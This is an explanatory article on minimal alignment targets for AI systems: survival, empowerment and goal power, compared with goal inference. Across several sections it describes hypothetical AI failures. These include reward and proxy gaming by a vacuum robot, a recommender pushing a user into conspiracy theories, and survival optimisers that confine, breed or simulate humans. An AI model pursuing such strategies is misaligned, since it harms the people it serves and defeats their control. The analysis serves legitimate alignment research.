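# Preserving human survival, options or power as a minimal goal for AI systems

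## What a minimal target for an AI system is

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as people would want them to. The technical part is finding training methods that reliably instil a given aim, and the other part is choosing that aim. The aim is called an *alignment target*, and it is what designers want an AI system to pursue or protect. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers six possible targets: a person's literal instructions, the intention behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their well-being, and moral values.

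Each of these would have the system serve what somebody says, wants or needs, or what morality requires. A *minimal target* requires only that the system protect a precondition of most human aims, without stating the aims themselves. Someone who hopes to raise children and someone who hopes to finish a novel both need to be alive and to have some power over what happens next.

There are four main candidates for a minimal target. A *survival objective* scores outcomes only by whether humans, or humanity, continue to exist. A target of *open options* requires the system not to rule out outcomes that people could still bring about, whether or not they ever do. *Empowerment*, a measure from information theory, is the most information that a person's actions could carry about the later state of the world. *Goal power* measures how many possible goals a person could attain, and how reliably. *A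 Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this measure from a list of axioms.

### States, actions and bits

Definitions of these targets share a few terms, which a simple example can introduce. Nadia leaves home at eight. By nine she can be at the office, the library, the market or her sister's house, but she can reach her sister's house in time only by bicycle. A household robot tidies up while she dresses.

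The *state* describes everything relevant at one moment, including where Nadia is, whether it is raining, and whether she can get into the bicycle shed. An *action* is something that she or the robot can do in that state. For instance, the robot can leave some boxes in the hall or stack them against the shed door. An action can lead to different new states, each with some *probability*. If Nadia waits for the bus, she might reach the office on time with probability 0.9 and arrive late with probability 0.1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in every state, or the probability of taking each action. "Cycle when it is dry, otherwise take the bus" is a simple policy.

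The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a measure covers. The boxes against the shed are harmless if it covers only the next minute, because Nadia is still looking for her shoes, but they prevent her from visiting her sister if it extends to nine o'clock.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions pick out one place among four, so a person who can reach any of four places for certain has two bits of choice. A person who can reach any of *k* outcomes for certain has log₂ *k* bits. With the shed blocked, Nadia can reach only three places, which gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Chance also lowers the figure. If her bus went to a random stop whichever one she asked for, her choice would carry less information about where she ends up. A survival objective gives the same score whether the shed is blocked or open,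 since Nadia is alive either way.

### The rival approach: goal inference

Instead of counting Nadia's options, the robot could find out where she wants to go and help her get there. This is *goal inference*, in which the assistant works out what a person wants and helps to achieve it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced its standard mathematical form, the *assistance game*.

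In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world. A reward function scores each state and pair of actions by how good they are for the human, and its parameter θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates those probabilities as it watches the human act. Both receive the human's reward, so the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include learning or teaching.

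Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below one third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely and sees two staples, it can infer that θ is between 0 and one third, and it should act on the average, one sixth. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

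The case also shows that a person who simply does the task well is not, in general, teaching the robot as well as she could. A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples. A robot that expects people to act this way would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she gives up the 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

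Research on the approach continues with harder problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a human build houses in Minecraft, a block-building video game, where there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and the assistant does not know which one the human has in mind. It can still learn something from the human's actions, because houses have a regular structure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to language-model assistants that are unsure what a user intends. *MindZero* (2026) points out that an assistant that waits too long to settle on a goal cannot help much, while one that settles early on the wrong goal can incur large penalties before it changes course.

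### Why anyone wants a thinner target

An AI can infer a person's goal only if there is a definite goal to infer. The original assistance game assumes there is one by keeping the person's goal, θ, fixed for the whole game, but people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food, and it is unclear which of the two instructions the assistant should follow.

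The problem is worse when the assistant can change the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy is to convert him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Using Bob's initial preferences throughout avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's successive preferences should count. Each one either leads to unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that in many settings only inaction counts as optimal.

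Even if a person's wishes never changed, they would be hard to infer from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into two hidden parts, the reward function and a *planner*, which turns a person's wants into a policy, biases and mistakes included. The paper proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, if Nadia goes to the office every day, she may want to be there and plan well, or she may hate the place and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Watching her for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her policy perfectly. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because the reversed Nadia is about as simple to describe as the sensible one, and a Nadia who wants nothing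 and merely follows a fixed routine is simpler still. An assistant that assumes nothing about how people plan cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

This theorem only rules out inferring what people want from observation alone. People do read one another's aims fairly well, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share some assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or an ordinary mistake. An assistant could be given those assumptions too, but somebody has to supply them, and they are partly assumptions about values.

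An AI system that serves more than one person also raises the question of whose wishes count. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several humans who may want very different things. The game is then subject to impossibility theorems from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a collective decision, and people may gain by misleading the robot about what they want. Current practice mostly ignores this problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that current methods of fine-tuning language models on human preferences treat those preferences as homogeneous and static.

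Another worry is who interprets a person's preferences. Gabriel lists preferences that an assistant should perhaps not take at face value: some harm the person who has them, some are malicious, and some belong to people who have learned to want little because they never had much. An assistant that corrects for these needs a standard, which its builders will have chosen, deliberately or not. Nadia's robot might decide that her visits to her sister upset her, and so leave the boxes against the shed. It may be right about the visits, but Nadia never agreed to its interpretation of her life, and a company that sells a million such robots would apply the same interpretation in a million homes.

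An assistant with a minimal target could avoid most of this because it doesn't need to work out what Nadia wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares such an assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter rather than choosing the best outcome for them. Heitzig and Potham go furthest, with a robot that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. They hypothesize that such a system could be useful as well as safe.

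A minimal target avoids only part of the inference problem. Heitzig and Potham's robot still needs a model of how a person would behave given each possible goal. That model is very nearly Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, one of the two things that nobody can infer from behaviour alone, so the robot's designers have to assume it. Empowerment doesn't need this model, because it depends only on what a person's actions could bring about. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different. Nadia has more bits of empowerment if "at the office, dry" and "at the office, wet" count as two outcomes than if they count as one, and information theory doesn't determine which way to count them.

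These difficulties have other answers besides a minimal target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing preferences with standards that fit a system's social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. It also argues that learned preferences work well enough for narrow jobs like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they trade one thing against another. That seems right, so a system that orders groceries does not need a minimal target. The case for one is strongest when a system acts across much of a person's life, or for a great many people, because nobody can write down or infer everything at stake. Even then, as Gabriel cautions, an AI system could be safe and reliable but still fall far short of what people truly desire.

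### Proxy gaming

Even a minimal target has to be turned into a score that a machine can compute. A common problem with such scores is *proxy gaming*, which means raising the score without improving what the designers wanted it to track. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example from a standard AI textbook. The designers of a vacuum robot want a clean floor, so they reward the robot each time it cleans up some dirt. The robot can earn the highest score by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, which leaves the floor no cleaner.

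A weak system might never find the trick, so the gap between the score and the clean floor could go unnoticed for years. A strong optimiser, meaning a system that is very good at finding high-scoring policies, is much more likely to find it. Gabriel warns that maximising even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous. Heitzig and Potham write that their own measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, and that a system that fully maximised it might drive those aspects into a bad state. Their robot therefore maximises softly, meaning it favours actions with higher scores without always taking the highest.

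For any minimal target, we can ask what it protects, what it ignores, and what a strong optimiser would do to score well on it. A survival objective applied to Nadia's morning might protect her life, ignore the blocked shed, and lead a strong optimiser to lock the front door so that no car can hit her.

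## Human survival as the target

Nadia's robot has to keep one person alive. A survival objective for a more powerful system would have to cover everybody, and its designers would first have to decide whether to preserve each person now alive, the human species, conscious beings of any kind, or everything that exists.

### What has to continue

A target that covers the people now alive scores an outcome by how many of them are still living at some later date. People not yet born don't count towards the score, so a birth can't make up for a death. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years unless medicine prevents death from old age, so over a century the score depends mostly on whether it does.

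A species-level target is met as long as any humans survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he considered the difference between the two wars far greater, because killing everyone would also end all later history. A species-level target is more extreme than Parfit's view, because it gives peace and the 99% war the same score unless the war makes the survivors more likely to die out. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a related criticism of Bostrom's classification of risks, in which genocide is not an existential risk because it destroys one people rather than all of humanity.

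Protecting the species and protecting living people can call for different policies. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that technical alignment work is clearly beneficial from both perspectives, but that the case for slowing AI down is much weaker when only people now alive count. A delay that makes AI safer for the species could mean that an eighty-year-old dies before the treatment that would have saved her is available.

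Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues against focusing on the species at all. If our descendants evolved into a new species, that alone would be no cause for concern. Even the replacement of humans by AI, she writes, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. A target built on this idea would protect conscious beings. It would permit a future without humans but rule out what Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society", which *Unpicking Extinction* describes as technologically advanced but without anyone who is conscious or whose welfare matters.

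That permission gives anyone who wants humans in particular to survive a reason to worry. Many people rank humans above chickens because humans are more intelligent and can experience more. An AI system that learned this way of ranking could design or meet beings that rank above humans, and by the same standard any resources it used for humans would do more good elsewhere. Counting all minds above some threshold equally doesn't remove the problem, because the system might fill the world with minds just above the threshold. Designers could instead commit the system to humanity specifically, much as a country defends its citizens without first proving that they are worth more than foreigners. This openly favours humans, and anyone who shares Greaves's impartial view will see little reason for it. Designers take a moral position in advance whether they commit the system to humanity or to impartiality.

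### The probability of survival

With that settled, the designers can state the objective as a probability. Let r₁ be the chance that extinction happens in the first year, r₂ the chance that it happens in the second year if it hasn't happened already, and so on. The probability of no extinction up to year T is

S(T) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T)

and the system should choose the policy that makes S(T) largest. If the risk is 0.1% every year, S(100) is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. Halving the yearly risk would raise it to about 95.1%.

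Published guesses are roughly this size. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical, which is equivalent to a steady yearly risk of 0.11–0.22%. Torres reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI alone at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. These estimates are subjective and include some disasters that humans would survive.

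The formula needs an end date, T. Greaves points out that humanity will certainly go extinct, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. The probability of surviving for ever is therefore zero under every policy, and a system that maximised it would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. The choice of T matters a great deal. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%, and the chance of lasting 3,000 is about 5%.

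A system could also exploit any fixed date. If T is 100 years, it could seal something deadly in containers that last 101 years without lowering its score. The designers could avoid the cut-off by adding up S(T) for every year, which gives the expected number of years that humanity lasts (999 if the annual risk stays at 0.1%). But this measure favours small chances of very long survival. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years gives ten million expected years, so the system would choose it over a guaranteed million years, even if the other 99% meant immediate extinction.

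Another difficulty is that nobody can measure the yearly risk, because there are no past human extinctions for a system to learn from. Bostrom notes that our species has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, but has no such record with the technologies it is now inventing. He adds that when an analysis puts a risk very low, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a study puts a danger at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study is badly flawed and the danger is really one in a hundred. The possible flaw then adds ten times as much risk as the study found.

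In practice, a survival optimiser would work from its own estimate of the risk, or from a stand-in such as population size. Both invite proxy gaming, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes to people as well as AI agents. For example, a system judged on its own risk estimates could score well by not looking for new dangers.

### The precondition argument

Why should a machine protect existence in the first place? *Worldwork for Ethics*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong, tries to derive an answer that does not depend on what anybody wants. It revises False Name (2022), in *Contrary to List of Lethality's point 22, alignment's door number 2*, which two readers had found hard to follow. Its central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

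1. Nothing good can be had unless something exists. Whatever the good turns out to be, it must exist, and so must everything it depends on.
2. People can be wrong about what is good, so any existing thing might hold some of the good, or all of it.
3. Destroying one thing brings the world a step nearer to destroying everything, which would end all good for ever.
4. Therefore nothing ought to be destroyed, humanity included.

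The essay introduces its argument with a zealot who believes that disembodied spirits want all physical existence destroyed, and who agrees with them. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could consistently will everyone to follow. According to the essay, the zealot's plan passes that test, since the spirits' will would live on. But if the spirits don't exist, the zealot will have destroyed everything good, and nobody will be left to discover the mistake. The essay therefore adds a principle called "Going-on" to Kant's: act so that further actions and decisions remain possible, and so that something exists for them to be about.

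The first premise is hard to deny, but it only makes existence necessary for anything good, not sufficient. As a commenter on the essay points out, people would go on existing and making decisions in hell as well as in heaven.

The second premise supports the opposite conclusion equally well. The smallpox virus might hold some unrecognised good, but it might also be an evil, or stand in the way of something better. If we know only that each possibility has a nonzero chance, we can't rank them. We would need to know how likely each one is and how much is at stake, and that requires at least a rough view of what is valuable.

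As for the third premise, destruction is usually not a step towards the end of the world. When Nadia eats an apple, she destroys it, but the tree grows more apples, and the food makes her better able to look after the tree.

Even if we granted all three, the conclusion wouldn't settle cases where two things cannot both last, as with the virus and the patient. The essay suggests in passing that life can sustain itself without having to destroy anything, but humans can't, because they have to eat. In one of the essay's examples, a driver must either hit a pedestrian who is crossing illegally or crash into a barrier and die. One person dies either way, so "destroy nothing" can't decide the case. The essay decides it by judging the driver's character, arguing that anyone willing to kill a person over a minor offence is unfit to make the choice.

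### Attempts to quantify Going-on

A machine would need a goal it can compute, and the essay suggests several. It could minimise the probability of annihilation. It could keep as many future actions available as possible and refuse any action that would rule out later ones. It could act as a "quartermaster" that supplies every living thing with what it needs, so that none has to harm another. Or it could minimise entropy, a measure of disorder in physics.

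Minimising the chance of annihilation and maximising the number of further actions left open can favour different plans. Suppose one plan carries a 1% chance of annihilation and otherwise leaves a thousand further actions open, while another carries a 0.5% chance and leaves ten. A system that minimises the chance of annihilation picks the second plan, while a system that counts further actions picks the first. The author hopes that the methods give the same results but cannot show that they do, and admits that the proposal is flawed if they don't.

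The author also warns about particular methods. The quartermaster needs a definition of life, and might sacrifice any living thing that the definition misses. Minimising entropy looks like the simplest method but is the most dangerous, because the most orderly arrangement of matter may be more orderly than any living human, and a system might decide that achieving it justifies destroying us. The danger is greater than the essay suggests, because a living body stays orderly by passing disorder to its surroundings as heat and waste. If a system counted the entropy of the body and its surroundings together, even breathing would work against its goal.

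Counting further actions is the most promising of these ideas because it at least refers to what somebody can do. But the essay does not specify whose actions count, or when two actions differ enough to count separately.

It does argue that Going-on would protect human freedom. However intelligent the quartermaster is, it can't be everywhere, and people might notice something it misses or find better ways to keep life going. The quartermaster should therefore let them think and live as they choose, and consult them through democratic institutions. This protection is weak because it depends on freedom being useful to the system. The less the system needs human ideas, the less reason it has to leave people free, and a system powerful enough to look after all existence would presumably need very few.

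### Hou and Green's five values

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) makes a narrower precondition argument, about human groups instead of everything that exists. It proposes five values for AI systems to align with: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education, and truth. Survival has to extend across generations because people age and die, so a group that doesn't reproduce or protect its environment disappears. People need society because children need families, the sick need carers, and everyone needs goods that others produce. They need education because humans have few detailed instincts and have to teach one another how to live, and what they teach must be true enough to keep them alive.

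Not every individual has to serve all five. A soldier may die to protect others, and not everyone has to have children. But Hou and Green want a powerful AI system to respect the whole list, because its effects could reach the entire species.

Hou and Green defend the list with a *reductio ad absurdum*, which derives an absurdity from the opposite view. They argue that if people valued the opposite of any item on the list, humanity would go extinct, leaving no one to value anything. They also cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that Kant's ethics assumes there are people to follow it, so the first duty is that humankind must exist.

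The reductio does not establish a contradiction, because a person can coherently prefer a future in which nobody has preferences, just as a committee can vote to dissolve itself even though its members cannot vote afterwards. Some philosophers come close to preferring such a future. Greaves mentions theories that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, theories on which it is unclear how much is lost if future people never exist, and the argument that humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be a net gain. Most people reject these views, but the views are not logical mistakes.

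Five values are still better than one, because a system that kept people alive but isolated and ignorant would satisfy survival while violating society, education and truth. Hou and Green consider reducing the list to a single rule, such as "do not go extinct", but object that the rule would obscure the values that make sense of it. Yet they justify the other four mainly by what human groups need to last. That justification fails once a machine can feed, breed and protect people who know nothing. Education would then need a separate defence, for example that an ignorant life is a worse one. Hou and Green leave room for this by saying that the values can be read more generously, as the foundation of flourishing as well as of survival.

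They also acknowledge that the list is too abstract for evaluating a language model's answers. Organisations would have to turn it into more specific principles, and different societies may interpret the same value in conflicting ways.

### Whether survival comes first

Hou and Green write that "survival must precede flourishing". This is plainly right about the order, because dead people can't flourish. It doesn't follow that any gain in survival, however small, outweighs any loss of everything else. People have to eat to do anything at all, but most don't spend the whole day reducing their risk of starvation. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the future, thought a surviving civilisation would probably be good, but not robustly so. Improving the future seemed to them more robustly worthwhile, if people can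 do it.

The best reply is that extinction can't be undone and would prevent a great many future lives. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with at least a billion people on it, there could be 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. This argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, that their value adds up, and that most of them would be worth living. Somebody who accepts these assumptions has good reason to put survival first, but giving a machine a survival objective would build in that conclusion without asking people whether they agree.

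### What a strong survival optimiser would do

Bostrom thinks that most existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, especially new technology. A strong survival optimiser that shared his view could raise its score by restricting what people do, and it would always have a reason to add restrictions because the risk never reaches zero. Suppose free people face a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, while people locked in well-guarded shelters face 0.01%. Their chances of surviving a century would be 90.5% and 99.0% respectively. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* reports a grimmer example from Stuart Armstrong, in which a system told to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

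One reply is that confinement is dangerous too. People in shelters depend on the machine that runs them, and if it has a 0.2% chance each year of a failure that kills everyone, the shelters score at most 82% over a century, which is lower than the score for leaving people free. A system that took this into account might prefer many independent settlements, and Bostrom himself argues that self-sustaining space colonies would make extinction much less likely. But a system that could run the shelters reliably enough would still confine people.

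A more promising reply is to use survival as a limit instead of a goal. The system would pursue some other task and reject any plan that pushed the chance of human survival below a set level. It would have no reason to remove the risks people already run, as long as the chance stayed above that level.

This makes a different failure more likely. A system with another task will meet the survival requirement with as few resources as possible, which may mean keeping a few thousand people in a bunker. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how this could happen with an AI that has to keep humans around. The AI might clone or breed the people who best suit its purpose and store them in whatever way takes the least space. The piece compares this to chicken farming. Farmers had every reason to keep chickens from dying out, but they wanted cheap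 eggs and meat, so they bred birds that lay faster and others that grow too heavy to walk, and kept them in miserable conditions.

The designers could require the system to keep everyone now living alive, or to maintain the present population. Either requirement would rule out the small bunker but not a very large one. If Anyone Builds It draws a different lesson from the farms, which come under pressure to treat chickens better only because some people care about the chickens themselves. An AI that treated humans well would likewise have to care directly about how their lives go. The argument rests on an analogy, but its point about incentives seems right. It is also a serious problem for a minimal target, since a system that cares directly about people's welfare is protecting more than a precondition.

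A system could also keep its score high by defining "human" loosely. If the definition is purely biological, frozen embryos might count. If it covers anything that carries on human thought, a computer simulation might count. *Worldwork for Ethics* has this problem. It argues against wish-granting AI by describing a machine that could satisfy every human wish, but only by killing everyone and simulating them afterwards. Later, the essay considers that a person might be fully describable as information, in which case a record of a person might be that person. It then concedes that a machine devoted to Going-on would carry out the same plan if it confirmed that the plan was best.

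A narrow definition also has drawbacks. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, because people might one day choose to change their biology, and he thinks that permanently preventing this could itself be a catastrophe. A cautious compromise would count only beings that are human on every plausible definition: biologically human, conscious, and descended from people now alive. This would make cheating harder, but it would also give a system that maximises survival a reason to stop people who want to change themselves.

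### Survival and existential risk

Bostrom defines *existential risk* as a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct prematurely or permanently and drastically lose its potential for desirable development, so the term covers more than survival. He describes four kinds. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and can't be repaired. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

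A population that lived forever in guarded shelters would fully satisfy an objective that required only human survival. Bostrom would call this outcome stagnation or a flawed realisation. He describes a similar case, in which a small population barely survives in a wrecked ecosystem and doesn't use the powerful technology around it. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* likewise lists a lifetime prison sentence beside death as a "terminal" outcome for an individual.

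Other philosophers also use "survival" to mean more than staying alive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a loss of control as a failure to survive if the AI systems that govern leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. A system that used their definition would therefore be free to abolish elections, though not to lock everyone up.

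The wider definitions deal with the shelters by reintroducing value judgements. Bostrom acknowledges that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, while flawed realisation and ruination depend on a judgement about which futures are good. His rule, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. A machine would need some view about what is desirable to follow it. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb, because there are moral aims besides preventing catastrophe.

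Like *Worldwork for Ethics*, Bostrom starts from the possibility that we may be wrong about what is good. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could pick a future that looked best at the time but turned out dismal. He wants humanity to keep, and if possible improve, its ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, rather than preserve everything. A score that counts only survival does not measure that ability.

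## Empowerment as a measure of influence

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions could change what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a drive for animals and robots that have no particular task. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, starts with examples of advantages that seem unrelated. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more ways to spend a week. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity that would cover all of these.

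An animal or robot that follows this drive raises its own empowerment. The measure becomes an alignment target when an AI system raises or protects a human's empowerment instead.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose Nadia switches her lamp either on or off, and a neighbour who can see only her window tries to tell which she chose. If both choices are equally likely, the neighbour starts out one bit short of knowing. The general measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

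H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here A is Nadia's choice, p(a) is the probability of each possible choice a, and the sum runs over all of them. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the state of the lamp, then

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

where H(A | X) is the uncertainty about her choice that remains once the neighbour has looked. A working lamp leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. A dead bulb leaves all of it, so the mutual information is zero. Swapping A and X in the formula gives the same number.

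Mutual information also depends on habit. If Nadia always switches the lamp on, the neighbour learns nothing from the window, so the mutual information is zero bits even though the switch works perfectly. *Channel capacity* removes the effect of habit by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce. It therefore depends only on the channel, which here is the switch, the wiring and the bulb.

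### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later perceives. Starting from a given state, *n*-step empowerment is

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Xₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, Xₙ is the outcome n steps later, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions.

The maximum matters because people often have many ways to do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and one leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, it gets the rare outcome only 1% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose freely between the two outcomes, so the maximum, or capacity, is one bit.

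In the original definition, Xₙ is the reading of the agent's own sensors, so influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see a person make a particular neuron fire, but the person will never know they control it if they never perceive the effect. Other versions use the full state of the world instead. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the whole sequence of states along the way.

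### Counting outcomes

In a deterministic world, knowing the sequence of actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when all k reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ k, as it was for Nadia's four places.

If an agent on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, it has 5 × 5 = 25 possible sequences of two actions.

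- On an open grid, the sequences lead to 13 different cells: the starting cell, the four next to it, and eight that are two moves away. Empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.
- In a corridor one cell wide, the agent can reach only five cells, and empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.
- In a locked cell, all 25 sequences leave the agent where it started, and empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

The agent can attempt the same 25 sequences in each case, so we learn very little about its influence by counting them.

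Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment on an open grid, where an agent can reach 61 cells and so has 5.93 bits of empowerment. A fixed box blocks some paths, which lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, each outcome includes the box's position as well as the agent's, so empowerment next to the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still move the box just as much.

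The designers of an assistant robot would face the same choice when modelling a person's senses. If the robot's model of Nadia records only her location, the robot will protect her freedom to move around but will have no reason to avoid throwing away her books.

### Noise

Suppose that Nadia's lamp ends up the way she wants 90% of the time, and the opposite way the other 10%. If she is equally likely to want it on or off, a neighbour who sees the lamp can guess her choice with 90% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is

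−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the lamp carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. No other way of choosing does better, so this is also her empowerment over the lamp. An occasional fault costs a lot: a switch that fails one time in ten loses almost half of its capacity. A switch that did the opposite of what she wanted 90% of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, because the neighbour could simply reverse the guess.

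The 2005 definition assumes that the agent fixes all n actions in advance (the *open-loop* form), but people usually look before they act. Suppose somebody rewires the switch at random each evening, and a label shows which way it works that night. If only the lamp counts as an outcome, a person who must set the switch before seeing the label has zero bits of influence, while one who can read the label first has one bit. *Closed-loop* versions, such as the one Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, let each action depend on everything the person has seen so far.

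### What death costs

Klyubin and colleagues suggest including danger simply by assuming that all actions have the same effect once an agent is dead. This gives empowerment a definite link to survival.

Suppose that death strikes with probability 1 − S whatever a person does, and that if she lives, she can bring about any one of k outcomes. An observer who finds her dead learns nothing about what she chose. An observer who finds her alive can read her choice from the outcome. The uncertainty about her choice therefore stays at H(A) with probability 1 − S and falls to zero with probability S, so

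I(A; X) = H(A) − (1 − S) × H(A) = S × H(A)

H(A) is at most log₂ k, which gives

**empowerment = S × log₂ k**

On the open grid with 13 reachable cells, a 10% risk of death lowers empowerment from 3.70 bits to 3.33. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment therefore has a reason to keep her alive, even without a separate rule about survival.

An empowerment optimiser also has less reason than a survival optimiser to lock people up. Suppose that a guarded shelter raises a person's chance of surviving from 90.5% to 99.0%, and that she could reach a million outcomes outside it. The shelter gives her more empowerment only if she can reach more than about 300,000 outcomes from inside.

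However, the same formula lets extra options make up for a risk of death. A person with 16 possible outcomes and a 50% chance of dying has 0.5 × 4 = 2 bits, the same as a person who is sure to live and has four possible outcomes. If Nadia's robot could add a fifth place to her four, it would accept any risk of killing her below about 14%, because log₂ 4 is about 14% smaller than log₂ 5. The trade is less extreme when people already have many options. Going from 1,000 outcomes to 1,001 justifies a risk of only about 1 in 7,000. But doubling them to 2,000 still justifies a risk of about 9%, and most people wouldn't accept that risk to double their options.

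The formula also gives no value to a life without options. If k is 1, empowerment is zero for every S, so a prisoner in the locked cell scores the same alive or dead. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, accept this equivalence and say that vanishing empowerment amounts to an agent's death. The equivalence is reasonable for a robot, which is no use if it can't affect anything, but it is clearly wrong for a person. A patient under anaesthetic has no empowerment over the next hour, so by this measure an assistant would have a reason to keep her alive only if its horizon extended past the time she wakes up.

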